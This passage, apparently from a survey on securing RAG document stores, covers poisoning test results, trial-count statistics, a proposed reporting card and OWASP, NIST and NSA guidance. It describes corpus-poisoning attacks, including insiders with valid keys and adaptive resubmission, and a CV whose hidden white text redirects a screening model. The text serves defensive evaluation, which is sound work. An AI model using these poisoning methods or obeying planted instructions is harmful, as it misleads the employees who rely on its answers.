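| False documents admitted from insiders with a valid key | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Unsigned edits detected | 150 of 150, within 24 hours |
| Insiders' signed edits detected | 10 of 50 (20%) |
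| Genuine new documents rejected | 36 of 1,900 (1.9%) |
| Genuine corrections rejected | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Answers affected per corrupted document | 3 for every 1,000 questions |
| Time to trace and remove | 6 days |
| Effect remaining after removal | 20% |

The overall admission rate is 73 of 400, or 18%, but that number depends on the mix of attackers. With 300 documents from insiders and 100 from outsiders, the same controls would have admitted about 211 of 400, or 53%. The separate rates show that the signature check works well against outsiders and that the company has little protection against its own staff.

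The overall rejection rate for genuine updates is similarly uninformative. The controls rejected only 60 of 2,000 updates, or 3%, but those included almost a quarter of the corrections. Employees may keep getting wrong answers because the controls rejected the documents that would fix them.

To measure the effect on answers, the testers left 50 false documents in the store and asked 1,000 questions about the subjects they covered. The system gave 40 wrong answers before the attack and 190 during it, so each document caused (190 − 40) / 50 = 3 additional wrong answers. After the testers removed the documents, the system still gave 70 wrong answers. The remaining effect was

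(70 − 40) / (190 − 40) = 30 / 150 = 20%

Some employees had presumably saved the false answers in documents of their own.

The number of people misled depends on how long the false documents stay:

additional wrong answers = questions a day × increase in the error rate × days until removal

If employees ask 200 questions a day about these subjects, the total is 200 × 0.15 × 6 = 180 wrong answers. Four of the six days passed before anyone reported a wrong answer, tracing the documents took one day, and removing them took another. Tracing them in an hour instead of a day would prevent about 29 wrong answers, while getting the first report two days earlier would prevent 60. This company should therefore make it easier for employees to report suspicious answers before it buys a faster tracing tool.

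Signatures require little computing time or storage for a corpus of 100,000 documents. Patil estimates that they add ten minutes of processing at ingestion, 37 megabytes of stored records and about 10 milliseconds per question. These figures leave out the time people spend approving documents, issuing keys and replacing stolen ones.

### How many trials are enough

A test in which no attack succeeds does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is

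(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly rule out a success rate p if the chance of seeing no successes at that rate is below 5%. For small rates, that takes about 3/p trials without a success. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 such trials.

By the same rule, zero successes in 200 trials is consistent with any true rate up to about 1.5%. Patil gives an upper limit of 1.9% for RAGShield, using a stricter convention that allows for error in both directions. By that standard, ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,800 trials with no successes. RAGShield's measured false-positive rate of zero has the same upper limit of 1.9%, so a company with 2,000 genuine updates a month could have up to 38 of them wrongly rejected.

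The difference between 1.9% and 0.1% matters because attackers can keep trying. If each false document has a 1.9% chance of admission, an attacker who submits 100 of them has an 85% chance of getting at least one in. If each has a 0.1% chance, the attacker's chance is about 10%.

Few published evaluations are large enough to tell these rates apart. In the survey by Kumar and Sahaym, 11 of the 21 evaluations used 100 target questions per dataset and two used 50. A perfect score on 100 questions is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

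Rewording the same questions is not an easy way around this. Suppose testers ask 30 questions in 100 wordings each, for a total of 3,000. If an attack fails on one wording, it will probably fail on most of the others. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of wordings per question and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, 3,000 trials are worth only about 59, and a perfect score leaves open a failure rate of about 5%. The same problem arises when testers submit many versions of one false document.

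Automated checks can handle 3,000 independent submissions in minutes, while human review would take 500 hours at ten minutes per document. Testers who have time for only 200 reviews should run them and report the upper limit on the attack success rate alongside the result. They also shouldn't stop early because the results look good, or leave out a single successful attack, which in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

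### The proposed harness and reporting card

Xu and colleagues propose a common test harness into which researchers could plug different attacks and defences. It has six stages: outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the prompt, generation of the answer, and response and repair. A researcher could, for example, add a signature check at ingestion and a tracing tool at the final stage, then run the same attacks with either one switched off.

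A company needs to test each control separately, as Patil did when running RAGShield's content checks without the signatures. It also needs to test the whole system, because controls can interfere with one another. For instance, a filter might discard the only signed document on a subject.

Every result would come with a short reporting card. The entries below describe the insider test from the invented company:

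| Field on the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Point of attack and point of defence | Corpus; checks at ingestion |
| Aim and target | False answers to unknown future questions |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Knows all rules and thresholds; has valid keys |
| Budget | 100 submissions from 20 accounts, of which 70 got in |
| System configuration | Names and versions of the retriever and model; five passages per question |
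| Assumptions | 1% of the existing store is already corrupt |
| Adaptive attacker? | Yes, revised documents after each refusal |
| Utility | 96% of questions answered correctly without an attack |
| Latency | Controls add 10 milliseconds per question |
| Uncertainty | 70% admitted, with a 95% interval of 60% to 78% |

The card would prevent some misleading comparisons. Xu and colleagues point out that PoisonedRAG's success rate, Topic-FlipRAG's shift in stance and RobustRAG's certified accuracy can't be ranked against one another. A card for each would show that the attackers had different aims, access and budgets.

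The proposal is a specification, and the survey describes it as "not executable evaluation software". Xu and colleagues released their screening records and classifications, but no program that runs attacks. Seven of the benchmarks they reviewed compare several defences, but each uses its own threat rules.

The card also has gaps for corpus integrity. It defines latency as the delay a control adds to an answer, and no field records how long an edit goes unnoticed or how long tracing takes. It doesn't require teams to report the share of documents with verifiable origin or the effect that remains after removal. It also sets no standard budgets or pass marks, so two teams could fill in every field and still run tests that can't be compared.

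The usual datasets are fixed collections of text, so software alone wouldn't be enough to measure admissions, edits and wrongly rejected updates. Researchers also need a corpus with a history: dated versions of each document, a list of who may change what, and working keys for the contributors. Wikipedia's public edit history could supply real, dated updates and corrections. Researchers would have to invent the permissions and keys, or persuade a company to release an anonymised history of its own.

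### What official and industry guidance requires

The guidance closest to this subject is *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security lists. It covers the document collections behind RAG systems. It tells operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, to audit the collection regularly for poisoning and hidden code, and to keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. In one example, a job applicant hides instructions in a CV as white text on a white background, and a screening system follows them.

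The entry contains no test. It doesn't specify how often to audit, how many planted documents an audit should find, or how many genuine ones it may reject. A company that looks at a few files once a year could say that it audits regularly.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth place to ninth with no change in scope, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). For the first time, the ranking drew partly on recorded incidents. The 7,714 incidents counted for a quarter of the result, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Incident records are a poor guide to how common corpus poisoning is, because a successful attack enters them only if somebody notices the false answers and finds the cause.

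OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is closer to a test. It contains 191 requirements at three levels of strictness, and one of its 12 chapters covers memory, embeddings and vector databases. One requirement, from another chapter, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can answer that with yes or no. An auditor can use requirements of this kind to establish that a company has a control, but not to measure how many false documents get past it.

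OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists 32 tests, including ones for embedding manipulation, indirect prompt injection and poisoned training sets. None is named for corpus integrity or the provenance of retrieved documents.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks covers retrieval corpora, but it gives testers only a common vocabulary, without criteria for passing a test. Patil maps RAGShield's features to 15 controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls for information systems. This mapping is Patil's own, not NIST guidance on RAG, but it shows that familiar requirements such as change control and event logging can apply to a document store with little adaptation.

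The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its stated scope is data used to "train & operate" AI systems, which could include a retrieval corpus, but most of its advice concerns training data. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of every change, hashes to detect tampering, and a digital signature from whoever makes each revision. They also recommend signatures that quantum computers can't break, which would rule out Ed25519, the signature method in RAGShield's design.

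Much of this would work for a company's document store, but the advice on telling an attack from ordinary change is less suitable. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance probably come from changing data, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack. PoisonedRAG changed almost no answers outside its target questions, so a company that watched only the system's overall accuracy would probably see no change.

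For web data, the agencies consider picking trusted domains case by case inadequate and recommend relying on claims that appear on many different sites. A network of 150 sites that republish the same articles would meet that condition. The agencies also advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled datasets not to use them until some form of trust infrastructure exists.

The document sets no pass mark, and the agencies say it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering training data at web scale. They give one firm rule for stored training data, which is to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to stop and audit the whole database. A RAG system reads its corpus every time someone asks a question, so an equivalent rule would require a check at every retrieval and a decision about what to tell the user when a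 check fails.
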